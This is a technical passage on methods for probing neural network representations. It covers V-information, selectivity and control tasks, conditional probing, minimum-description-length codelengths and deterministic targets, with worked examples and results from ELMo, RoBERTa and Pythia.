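Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive suitable probe families from the principle that a property should not seem readable in one model and unreadable in another merely because their coordinates differ. Two models can produce identical outputs and still use different internal coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns the final hidden states of one such model into those of the other. They therefore require the probe family to stay the same under affine maps. To keep the probe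 simple, they also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. Only polynomials up to some fixed degree satisfy both conditions, and linear probes are the case of degree one.

This is a good argument for linear probes over, say, probes limited to a few individual neurons, since picking out neurons depends on the coordinates, but it does not determine the degree. The proof concerns the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that the middle layers, where most probing happens, may have different symmetries.

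V can also be very large. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used a fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the observer to study over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. GPT-5-mini labelled listings with a decision to select or pass. They trained one copy of Llama to predict the decision from the text and another to predict it without the text, using listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The V-information in the listings was 0.143 bits higher in the later period, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in what the listings revealed to people. A linear probe on word counts could not replace Llama here, because the question was what an AI shopping agent can use.

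### Simple or complex probes

Pimentel and colleagues favoured the most accurate probe, however complex. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the best-known argument for simple probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input.

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. For part of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags. Their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo were as follows.

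| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the random one. Reducing it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

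Hewitt and Liang also found that the neural probe often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, when the correct tag was singular. They suggested that the representation did not itself contain the plural proper noun label, and that the probe had inferred it by combining two signals, a plural ending and a proper name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

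Barez and colleagues still advise researchers to prefer simple probes and to be cautious when only a nonlinear probe succeeds. They cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues about a related method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. A complex enough matching function can find the algorithm even in a network with random weights.

But a simple probe can miss information that the representation contains. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word that each word depends on in the syntax tree. A neural probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. The neural probe also got 93.0% on the control task, so memorising could explain the difference. But neural probes remained the most accurate after being tuned for selectivity, and Hewitt and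 Liang concluded that a bilinear function probably misses some of the syntax in ELMo.

In a clearer case, Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes on the activations of small language models and applied each to the subject and the verb of a sentence, which gave 60 scores. They then trained another predictor on these scores to judge whether the subject and verb agree in number. Agreement depends on a product, because singular with singular and plural with plural are both correct. They measured AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

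| Model | Linear | One product of two weighted sums | All products of two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The linear predictor misses much of the target. The family with all products contains every predictor in the middle column, so its V-entropy can't be higher than that column's. Yet it did worse on held-out data because it nearly memorised its training examples, and this shortfall in training outweighed its advantage in V-entropy. The problem is worse on raw activations, which have 3,072 numbers per example. A full quadratic probe on them has about 4.7 million coefficients per label, compared with 3,073 for a linear probe.

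V-information resolves part of the disagreement because the linear and neural probes estimate different quantities, so both can be right. The choice between them depends on the claim. To support a claim that the network has made a target easy to read, researchers need a probe family too weak to perform the network's computation itself. They need a strong family to support a claim that a representation lacks a target. Researchers should choose the family before seeing which one gives the larger gain, and Hewitt and colleagues likewise recommend choosing it for reasons outside the theory.

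However, V-information does not settle whether labels the probe memorises should count as information read from the representation. A linear probe on ELMo predicts 71.2% of the random tags, so the representation has considerable linear V-information about meaningless labels. The definition ignores how many examples the probe needs to learn them, whereas codelength takes into account how hard the probe is to learn.

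Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, reject probe losses as a measure of information because they depend on the probe and on the scale of the target, and can violate the data-processing inequality. They instead trained a network to compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, and computed the mutual information between codes from how often they occurred together. But V-information violates the data-processing inequality by design. Their method also has an observer built in, since the compressing network determines which distinctions are kept. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret only comparisons within a single setting, partly because the number of codes limits how large the mutual information can be.

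### Conditional probing

To measure the conditional gain, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline and the representation joined together, and another on the baseline joined to a list of zeros. The difference in their scores estimates

I_V(φ(X)→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, φ(X))

This requires a family that accepts several inputs and can ignore any of them. Linear probes and ordinary neural networks can ignore an input by setting its weights to zero. A neural probe with a frozen, random first layer can't, because that layer mixes the inputs before any trainable weight acts on them.

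The relation to the probe gain follows by subtraction:

conditional gain − probe gain

= [H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, φ(X))] − [H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|φ(X))]

= H_V(Y|φ(X)) − H_V(Y|B, φ(X))

= I_V(B→Y | φ(X))

The conditional gain minus the probe gain is the information that the baseline adds for an observer who already has the representation. This difference is never negative, because the observer can ignore the baseline. It is zero only if the baseline adds nothing that the probe family can use.

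With limited probes, the two can differ even when the representation determines the baseline, because the probe family may be unable to read the baseline from the representation. Garg, working with R² and perfect predictors, describes the difference as information that the baseline carries and the representation has discarded. For a limited probe, "discarded or made harder to read" is more accurate.

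Conditioning does not always change the conclusion. Garg gave linear probes features describing where players had placed discs in Othello, but not the captures that change a disc's owner. Adding the network's activations raised accuracy by 18 points when the probe had to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, but did not raise it when the probe had to distinguish black from white. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from that of a probe on the activations gave nearly the same gain for the player-relative labels and a slightly negative gain for colour. A conditional gain can also shrink when the data change, even if the representation does just as well relative to what is possible.

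Researchers also use conditional V-information outside probing. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses it to measure, in bits, how much a description of a person helps predict that person's ratings beyond what the item being rated contributes. The item plays the role of B. Researchers can then compare different ways of describing people.

### The layers of ELMo and RoBERTa

Conditional probing answered a question that Hewitt and Liang had raised about ELMo, which has an embedding layer and two contextual layers. Linear probes for part of speech were right 97.2% of the time on the first contextual layer and 96.6% on the second, which suggested that the first encodes part of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer only makes the word easier to identify, and that the probe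 guesses the tag from the word.

If so, giving both probes the embedding should reduce the first layer's advantage. Hewitt and colleagues did this for five properties, with linear probes on English text. The table shows gains in bits over the embedding layer.

| Property | Probe gain, layer 1 | Probe gain, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
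| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the 17 tags, the first layer's advantage falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of it came from information already in the embedding. For dependency labels, most of the advantage remains.

In the sentiment row, the conditional gain for layer 1 is smaller than the probe gain. This is impossible for the true quantities, so it must come from estimation error. Differences of about 0.01 bits in this table are therefore unreliable.

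RoBERTa, a language model with twelve contextual layers, shows the effect across more layers. These gains in bits follow from the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report for each layer.

| Layer | Part of speech, probe gain | Part of speech, conditional gain | Dependency label, probe gain | Dependency label, conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
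| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

The gain for part of speech falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but by only 3% when measured by conditioning. The effect of context on part of speech is still readable in the later layers, but what the word alone reveals about it becomes less readable. At layer 12, this loss accounts for a difference of 0.044 bits between the two gains. For dependency labels, the decline is smaller with conditioning but doesn't disappear. For named entities and sentiment, both methods give the same trend.

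These models are old, and the specific layers matter little now. But the experiment still shows that a probe's gain can fall without the network losing the information it computed from context.

### Two bits

The two gains can differ much more than this. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the target be Y = a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The baseline is the full input, B = (a, b), and the representation is φ = a AND b, which is 1 only if both are 1. The probes are linear-logistic, meaning they compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant and turn the result into a probability that Y = 1. Without any input, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit.

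**The baseline alone.** The probe's score is s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. For any weights,

s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The target is 1 for the two inputs on the left and 0 for the two on the right, so the probe can't give the left-hand inputs higher scores on average. Define the margin m as the score where Y = 1, and as minus the score where Y = 0. The four margins add up to zero. The cross-entropy of each item is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is a convex function of m, so its average is at least its value at the average margin. That value is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The probe can do no better than guessing, and I_V(B→Y) = 0.

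When the probe sees only the representation, φ is 1 with probability 1/4, in which case both flips are 1 and Y is certainly 0. With probability 3/4, φ is 0. Three equally likely inputs remain, and Y is 1 for two of them, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. A logistic probe can approximate these probabilities as closely as desired, so I_V(φ→Y) = 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

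For every input, a + b − 2φ equals Y. A probe that receives a, b and φ together can therefore use the score k(a + b − 2φ − ½), which classifies every input correctly. The probe's cross-entropy approaches zero as k grows, so the V-information is 1 bit.

The probe gain is therefore 0.311 − 0 = 0.311 bits, and the conditional gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The baseline adds the difference, 0.689 bits, for an observer who already has φ, even though it gives the linear probe 0 bits by itself.

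Whether φ deserves credit for the whole bit depends on the question. A linear probe gets no information about Y from a and b alone, but it can determine Y once it also has φ, because the AND supplies the product that the probe can't compute. If later parts of a network can read both the input and φ, the whole bit is a fair measure of what φ contributes to them.

The conditional gain is misleading, however, as an account of what φ contains, because φ alone leaves more than two thirds of the uncertainty about a XOR b. If the representation were a XOR b, the conditional gain would also be 1 bit, so it can't distinguish a network that has computed the target from one that has computed only a useful ingredient. The probe gain can distinguish them, since it would be 1 bit for XOR and is 0.311 for AND. The ingredient also need not be specific to XOR. Of the sixteen functions that turn two bits into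 one, ten would give the full conditional gain, including OR and "a but not b". The other six are the constants, a, b and their opposites, which a linear probe could already compute from the input.

The credit each variable gets also depends on the order in which the observer receives them. If the observer receives the baseline B first, B gets 0 bits and φ gets 1. If the observer receives φ first, φ gets 0.311 bits and B gets 0.689. Both orders add up to 1 bit, and nothing in the theory makes either one the correct way to divide the credit.

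The probe family matters even more than the order. Lee and Kondor ran a similar test, with two bits spread over 64 numbers by a random affine map. A linear probe stayed at chance, with 50.1% balanced accuracy, and a quadratic probe reached 100%. Letting the probes in the two-bit example also multiply their inputs changes the results as follows.

| Probe family | B alone | φ alone | Both | Probe gain | Conditional gain |
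|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-logistic | 0 | 0.311 | 1 | +0.311 | 1 |
| Quadratic-logistic | 1 | 0.311 | 1 | −0.689 | 0 |

Both rows have the same input, representation and target. The quadratic probe can compute the product itself, so φ adds nothing to the input, and φ alone is worse than the input because it doesn't distinguish between the three cases in which it is 0. Reporting all three V-informations, not only a gain, would show readers which of these situations applies.

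## What does description length measure that a gain does not?

V-information is the same whether finding the best probe in a family takes ten labelled examples or ten million. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that also reflects how hard the probe is to find. This measure, the codelength, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including any bits that person needs to reconstruct the probe. It is short when a probe predicts the target well and is easy to learn.

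### The transmission game

Alice has n representations, r₁ to rₙ, and their labels, y₁ to yₙ. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, she can always use a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label.

If Alice and Bob shared a trained probe p, she could give likely labels shorter codewords. The best such code takes −log₂ p(yᵢ|rᵢ) bits for each label, for a total of

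L_p = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|rᵢ)

This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the items instead of averaged. But Bob can't have the trained probe, because training it requires the labels. In the variational code, Alice sends him the probe's weights. In the online code, Bob trains the probe himself as the labels arrive.

### The variational code

Sending every weight at a fixed precision would be wasteful. Voita and Titov's main probe had about two million weights. At 8 bits each, these would take over 16 million bits, about three times as many as a uniform code for all 950,028 labels in their dataset. The variational code sends each weight only as precisely as good predictions require:

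1. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights.
2. Alice trains a distribution β over the weights instead of a single value for each one. If β is wide for some weight, its exact value hardly matters.
3. She sends weights θ drawn from β, and then sends the labels using the probe with those weights.

The codelength is

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|rᵢ)]

where the average is over weights drawn from β. The KL term is the cost of the probe. It is zero if β equals the prior, and it grows as β concentrates on particular values that the prior considers unlikely. Alice trains the probe by minimising L_var itself, so a more expensive probe is worthwhile only if it saves at least as many bits on the labels. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero, so training also removed units that the probe didn't need.

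### The online code

The online code never sends any weights. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and its training procedure. They also divide the data into blocks that end at items t₁, t₂ and so on, up to n.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with a uniform code.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those labels. They follow the same procedure from the same seed, so they get identical probes.
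4. Alice uses this probe to send the next block. Both then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they continue in this way until Bob has every label.

If θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, the codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data and each later block roughly doubled the total amount of data sent, so the code required ten rounds of training. The probe trains on each label only after that label has been sent, so the online codelength is a sum of held-out losses.

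A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the labels state whether each of eight words is a noun, and compare two representations. The "noun feature" is a single number, 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. "Word identity" gives each word its own arbitrary code. The probe is a lookup table. For each value of the representation, it counts the labels it has seen, m, and how many of them were "yes", m₁. It then predicts "yes" with probability

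(m₁ + ½) / (m + 1)

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives this formula as an alternative to the plain frequency m₁/m. After one "yes", the plain frequency is 1, so a later "no" would have probability zero and an infinite codelength.

| Word | Noun? | Probability of the correct label, noun feature | Bits | Probability of the correct label, word identity | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
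| cat | yes | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| eat | no | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| lamp | yes | 3/4 | 0.42 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| sing | no | 3/4 | 0.42 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| cat | yes | 5/6 | 0.26 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| sing | no | 5/6 | 0.26 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| lamp | yes | 7/8 | 0.19 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| eat | no | 7/8 | 0.19 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Total | | | 3.74 | | 5.66 |

A uniform code would take 8 bits. With enough data, the lookup table predicts perfectly from either representation, so both have the maximum V-information of 1 bit per label. Their codelengths differ because a probe given the noun feature can apply what it learned from "cat" to "lamp", while a probe given word identity has to learn the label for each word separately.

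### The area under the learning curve

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes these measures with a "loss-data curve", which plots a probe's expected held-out loss against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing score is the height of the curve at one dataset size. V-entropy is the height the curve approaches with unlimited data, if training finds the best probe in the family. The online codelength of n labels is the area under the curve from zero to n. Sending the labels in blocks approximates this area with rectangles.

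The area has two parts:

expected L_online = n·H_V(Y|R) + Σ [L(i) − H_V(Y|R)]

The first term is the codelength of the labels under the best probe. The sum, C(R), is the extra codelength from predicting with worse probes along the way. The codelength therefore includes a probe's shortfall from the best one as part of what it measures, whereas in an estimate of V-information that shortfall is an error.

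Subtracting the representation's codelength from the baseline's gives

L(B) − L(φ(X)) = n·[H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|φ(X))] + [C(B) − C(φ(X))]

The first bracket is the difference in V-information, and multiplying it by n gives the bits saved on the labels. The second bracket gives the bits saved on learning. In the eight-word example, with word identity as the baseline, the codelength gain is 1.92 bits, all of it saved on learning because the V-information difference is zero. With 1,024 labels, the codelengths would be 10.7 and 19.3 bits, so the total gain would grow to 8.7 bits, but the gain per label would shrink from 0.24 bits to less than 0.01.

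### Random labels in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested their measure on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task with ELMo and on its control task, which assigns each word one random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. ELMo's layer 0 is its embedding layer.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
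|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit | 163 kbit | 267 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit | 85 kbit | 470 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit | 103 kbit | 612 kbit |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, which sometimes depend on context that the embedding layer lacks. But the random tags take 302 kilobits to send and the real tags only 173, because the probe must learn each word's random tag separately. The variational probe for the random tags is also larger. After training removed unneeded units, its two hidden layers kept 214 and 137 units, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

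With layer 0 as the baseline, layer 1 has a codelength gain of 77 kilobits for the real tags, or 0.08 bits per label. For the random tags, the gain is −213 kilobits, because context makes the word harder to identify.

This old experiment is still the main evidence that codelength is more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated it using ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags, while the two narrowest were more accurate on the real tags. The online codelength was always shorter for the real tags, but the size of the difference varied because codelengths ranged from 163 to 173 kilobits for the real tags and from 275 to 438 kilobits for the random tags.

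They also trained the original probe from five random seeds. On the real tags, one seed gave accuracies of 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, while another gave 97.38% and 97.48%, reversing which layer scored higher. The codelengths of the two layers were clearly different for every seed.

The variational and online codes mostly agree as well. In a further experiment on seven linguistic tasks, they ranked the contextual layers differently on only two, named entities and relations between words. On named entities, the online code took 27 kilobits for layer 1 and 26 for layer 2, while the variational code took 27 and 30.

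### The cost of the probe

The variational code gives the probe's share of the codelength separately, as the KL term. For the online code, Voita and Titov estimate this share by subtracting the total cross-entropy of the final probe, the one trained on all the data, from the codelength. In the eight-word example, the final lookup table gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 with the noun feature and 0.83 with word identity. The labels would then take 1.22 and 2.10 bits, which leaves 2.53 and 3.56 bits for the probe. By this estimate, learning accounts for only 1.03 of the 1.92 bits gained. It actually accounts for all 1.92, and the estimate is too low because the final probe has not finished learning.

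Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call this subtraction a non-rigorous heuristic, because nobody could reconstruct the model from the remaining bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, agree that an online code encodes only labels, not parameters. But they prove that if the final model fits its training labels almost perfectly, the remainder is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the model's parameters. This description length is relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce. The theorem doesn't cover a probe that still makes many errors on its training data, such as a linear probe for a target that is not linearly readable.

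This makes a chart that divides an online codelength into "data" and "model" only a rough guide. The total codelength is unaffected and is still the length of a valid code for the labels.

### Choosing the family and the learning algorithm

Voita and Titov argue that codelength makes it unnecessary to search for a good probe setting. This is true for the settings they tried, but all of their probes were neural networks trained with the same optimiser on the same data. Codelength still depends on the probe family and the training method, which the sender and receiver have to agree on.

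The eight-word example shows how the learning algorithm affects codelength. Suppose the lookup table predicts with (m₁ + 0.1)/(m + 0.2), which makes it more confident after each label. The family is the same, so V-information doesn't change, but the codelength falls from 3.74 to 2.48 bits for the noun feature and from 5.66 to 4.50 bits for word identity. If the labels were noisy, the added confidence would make the codes longer.

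In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), Donoway, Joren and colleagues discuss the same dependence in language models fine-tuned on new tasks. A high learning rate might produce a better final model but a longer code, because the early predictions were worse. They consider this dependence useful, since training procedures differ in how efficiently they learn from data. For probing, however, it means that a codelength describes a representation together with a learner, so a comparison between two representations should use the same learner for both.

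Trying several settings is a minor problem, because if Alice picks the best of 100 agreed settings, she can tell Bob which one it was in under 7 bits. The choice matters more when it is between probes that can learn different functions, such as linear and quadratic probes.

Bob is also given the representations, which don't count toward the codelength. A network that needs fifty layers to compute the noun feature therefore has the same codelength as one that needs two.

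### Rankings that depend on dataset size

The bits saved on the labels grow in proportion to the number of labels n, while the bits needed for learning typically grow more slowly. If one representation is quick to learn from and another eventually allows better predictions, which one has the shorter codelength depends on how many labels the researcher has. This is Whitney and colleagues' main criticism of codelength, and it applies to accuracy as well.

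In their example, each input is a string of d random bits. The label is the parity of a secret subset of those bits, which is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label that is wrong with probability α, and the other is the raw bits.

A probe can use the noisy label immediately, but the noisy label doesn't become more useful with more examples. If α is 0.1, a probe given the error rate needs 0.469 bits per label. The raw bits are useless at first. Each label gives one equation about the secret subset, and once the probe has d independent equations, it can solve them and predict every later label with certainty. Until then, each label that doesn't follow from earlier ones takes 1 bit to encode, so the total never exceeds d bits. The table gives the expected codelengths for d = 100.

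| Labels sent | Noisy label | Raw bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 bits | 50 bits |
| 100 | 47 bits | 99 bits |
| 200 | 94 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 469 bits | 100 bits |

The order reverses at about 213 labels, assuming the probe can solve the equations. If the secret subset contains at least two bits, a linear probe learns nothing from the raw bits however many labels it has, so the noisy label is always better.

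Whitney and colleagues also found reversals in real data. They compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, eight numbers from a network that had learned to compress the digits, and features from a network trained on other images. The eight numbers gave the shortest code with 60 labels, but with 31,936 labels the features from the network trained on other images gave a code less than half as long as either of the others.

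They also repeated the ELMo part-of-speech experiment with different dataset sizes, and the codelength gain of the first contextual layer (layer 1) over the embedding layer (layer 0) went from negative to positive. With 461 labels, the code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, the code for layer 1 was 43% shorter.

Voita and Titov's result for random tags at layer 0 probably depends on the amount of text in the same way. The random tags need many bits only while new words are still appearing, whereas ambiguous words keep adding bits to the code for the real tags. With enough text, the random tags should have the shorter code.

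A reversal is a valid result when the question is about a particular number of labels. Someone who will only have 100 labels, for example, is better off with the noisy copy. But a researcher who wants to describe what a network has made easy to learn usually has no reason to prefer one dataset size to another.

### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of the predictor instead of the size of the dataset. The researcher chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of training examples that brings the expected loss down to ε:

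SC(ε) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

The surplus description length is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at ε:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), over all i from 1 to infinity

Surplus description length counts the extra bits needed to encode the labels while the probe is still learning to reach a target loss ε. It leaves out the bits that a probe with loss ε would need anyway. If no probe can reach a loss of ε from the representation, surplus description length is infinite, and so is ε sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach that loss.

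In the ELMo experiment with 474,838 labels, layer 2's ordinary codelength was 1.24 times layer 1's. With ε = 0.1, layer 2's surplus description length was 2.6 times layer 1's, because this measure leaves out most of the bits that both layers need to encode the labels. Layer 1 reached the required loss with 237,967 labels and layer 2 with 474,838. These were the smallest tested dataset sizes that met the requirement, so the exact sample complexities may be smaller.

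However, the ranking can now depend on ε. In the parity example, if ε is 0.5 bits, the noisy label meets this standard from the start, while the raw bits need about 100 labels and have a surplus of about 50 bits. If ε is 0.1 bits, the raw bits need just over 100 labels and have a surplus of about 90 bits, and the noisy label never meets the standard. The advantage over codelength is that the researcher states ε openly and that collecting more labels does not change the quantity being measured.

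Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its validation loss as ε. Any representation that retains the relevant information can then reach ε, given a suitable probe and enough data. The measure therefore includes a full-input baseline, and its result depends on how well the large model performs.

Both measures need a lot of data. If no dataset size reaches ε, they give only a lower bound. This happened for all three ELMo layers with 461 labels, and for layer 0 even with 474,838. A lower bound can't distinguish a representation that needs twice as many labels from one that will never reach ε. It is quite plausible that layer 0, which has no context, will never reach it.

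Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Whitney and colleagues trained probes at ten dataset sizes, four times at each size, and then searched more finely near the threshold. The part-of-speech experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor.

The theorem on the accuracy of the estimate requires far more data, because it assumes many independent datasets. For losses between 0 and 1, it would take about 53 million examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that a sum over 1,000 dataset sizes is within 10 units of the true value. The experiments used repeated samples from a single dataset, which the theorem doesn't cover.

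Donoway and colleagues avoid having to choose ε by subtracting the test loss that the final model actually achieves:

excess description length = L_online − n·L_test

Researchers can compute this from any dataset, but it again depends on n. It is zero on average if the labels are random and independent of each other, because the training labels then don't help predict the test labels. It would not be zero for Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because those stay the same in the test data.

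### Recent uses

Codelength sometimes leads to the same conclusions as simpler scores. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, studied a small version of Chronos, Amazon's model for forecasting time series. They gave it pure sine waves and trained linear probes to tell whether the frequency was above or below various thresholds. In all four decoder blocks, the online code was almost 100% shorter than a uniform code. At the output layer the reduction was smaller, especially for low frequencies.

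Accuracy followed the same pattern. It was nearly perfect in the four blocks and 86.1% to 99.5% at the output layer, where it was again lowest at low frequencies. With random labels, the probe's code was longer than the uniform code, which confirmed that the probe could not compress noise. Held-out accuracy near 50% would have supported the same conclusion. Pagani and colleagues also compared the probe with a uniform code and not with a probe on the raw signal, so their codelengths don't show whether frequency is easier to learn from Chronos's representations than from the raw signal.

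van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, obtained more from the measure. They trained small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten times each with different random seeds. At many points during training, they used variational probes on seven linguistic tasks. They reported the probe's macro-F1 score and the ratio of its codelength to the codelength from the same model before training.

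The F1 scores improved with model size on both syntactic and semantic tasks. The codelength ratios were similar across model sizes for syntactic tasks such as part of speech, but for semantic tasks such as sentiment they were 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models with more than 100 million parameters. Training therefore shortened the code for syntax by about the same proportion in small and large models, which the F1 scores alone would not have revealed. But a larger model may have a shorter code even before training, so similar ratios do not mean that syntax is equally easy to learn from models of every size.

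## What happens when the target is a deterministic function of the input?

Many probing targets follow from the input by a fixed rule, Y = g(X). Examples are the number of words in a sentence, whether the brackets in a program match, and the position on an Othello board after a list of moves. Someone who sees X and has unlimited computation can apply the rule and be certain of the label, so

H(Y|X) = 0

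I(X;Y) = H(Y)

The full input already carries all the information about the target. With perfect probes, the gain of a representation over the full input is

I(φ(X);Y) − I(X;Y) = −H(Y|φ(X))

This is zero if the representation determines the target and negative if it doesn't. No network can make it positive.

Measured gains over the full input are still often positive because the probe or its training is limited. By the data-processing inequality, this is the source of positive gains for any target. But when labels are partly random, some of the baseline probe's loss is noise that no probe could remove, whereas with a deterministic target all of the loss is removable in principle. A gain can therefore be as large as the target's entire entropy, and a better baseline probe can eliminate it without any change to the network.

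Examples and derivations below that name no source are the author's own.

### Four cases

If the baseline probe can already read the target from the full input, the baseline V-entropy is zero and the gain is −H_V(Y|φ(X)), which is at most zero whatever the network does. For example, a linear probe on nine bits can compute whether most of them are 1 by adding them up, so a network that computes the majority and a network that copies its input both have a gain of zero. Real data can come close to this. Garg trained a classifier to label statements that one number is larger or smaller than another as true or false, using short runs of characters and words from each statement. It was right on 97% to 99% of them, which leaves a probe on a language model's activations at most three points of accuracy to gain.

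If the probe family can't predict the target from the input at all, H_V(Y|X) equals H(Y) and the gain can be anything from zero to H(Y). For linear probes, one such target is the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The maximum gain depends on how balanced the labels are, not on how hard the rule is to compute. A representation that holds the parity of 2 bits and one that holds the parity of 1,000 bits both give a gain of exactly 1 bit.

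A baseline that contains only part of the input, such as a word without its sentence, may leave even an unlimited observer uncertain. The V-entropy then includes both information missing from the baseline and information that the baseline contains but the probe can't use. A representation may supply either kind, and the gain adds them together. Suppose a, b and c are fair coin flips, the baseline is (a, b), the probes are linear, and the target's four labels encode the pair (a XOR b, c). The V-entropy is 2 bits, one because c is missing and one because a linear probe can't compute XOR.

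| Representation | What the network did | Gain over (a, b) | Gain over full input | Conditional gain over full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Copied everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a XOR b | Computed XOR, dropped c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a XOR b, c | Computed XOR, copied c | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A network that copies and a network that computes XOR have the same gain over the partial baseline. The gain over the full input doesn't separate them either, because the network that computed XOR also lost c. Only the conditional gain over the full input separates them, because it is 1 bit if and only if the network has computed XOR.

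For numerical targets scored with R², Garg describes the missing information as headroom, which is the best score possible from the full input (the ceiling) minus the best score possible from a declared simple description of the input (the floor). Garg proves that headroom can vanish either because the floor rises or because the target can no longer be predicted from the full input. With a deterministic target, the ceiling is always 1, so only a rising floor can remove the headroom. Garg recommends dividing a probe's gain by the headroom, but this is impossible when the declared description is the whole input, because the floor is then also 1 and the headroom is 0.

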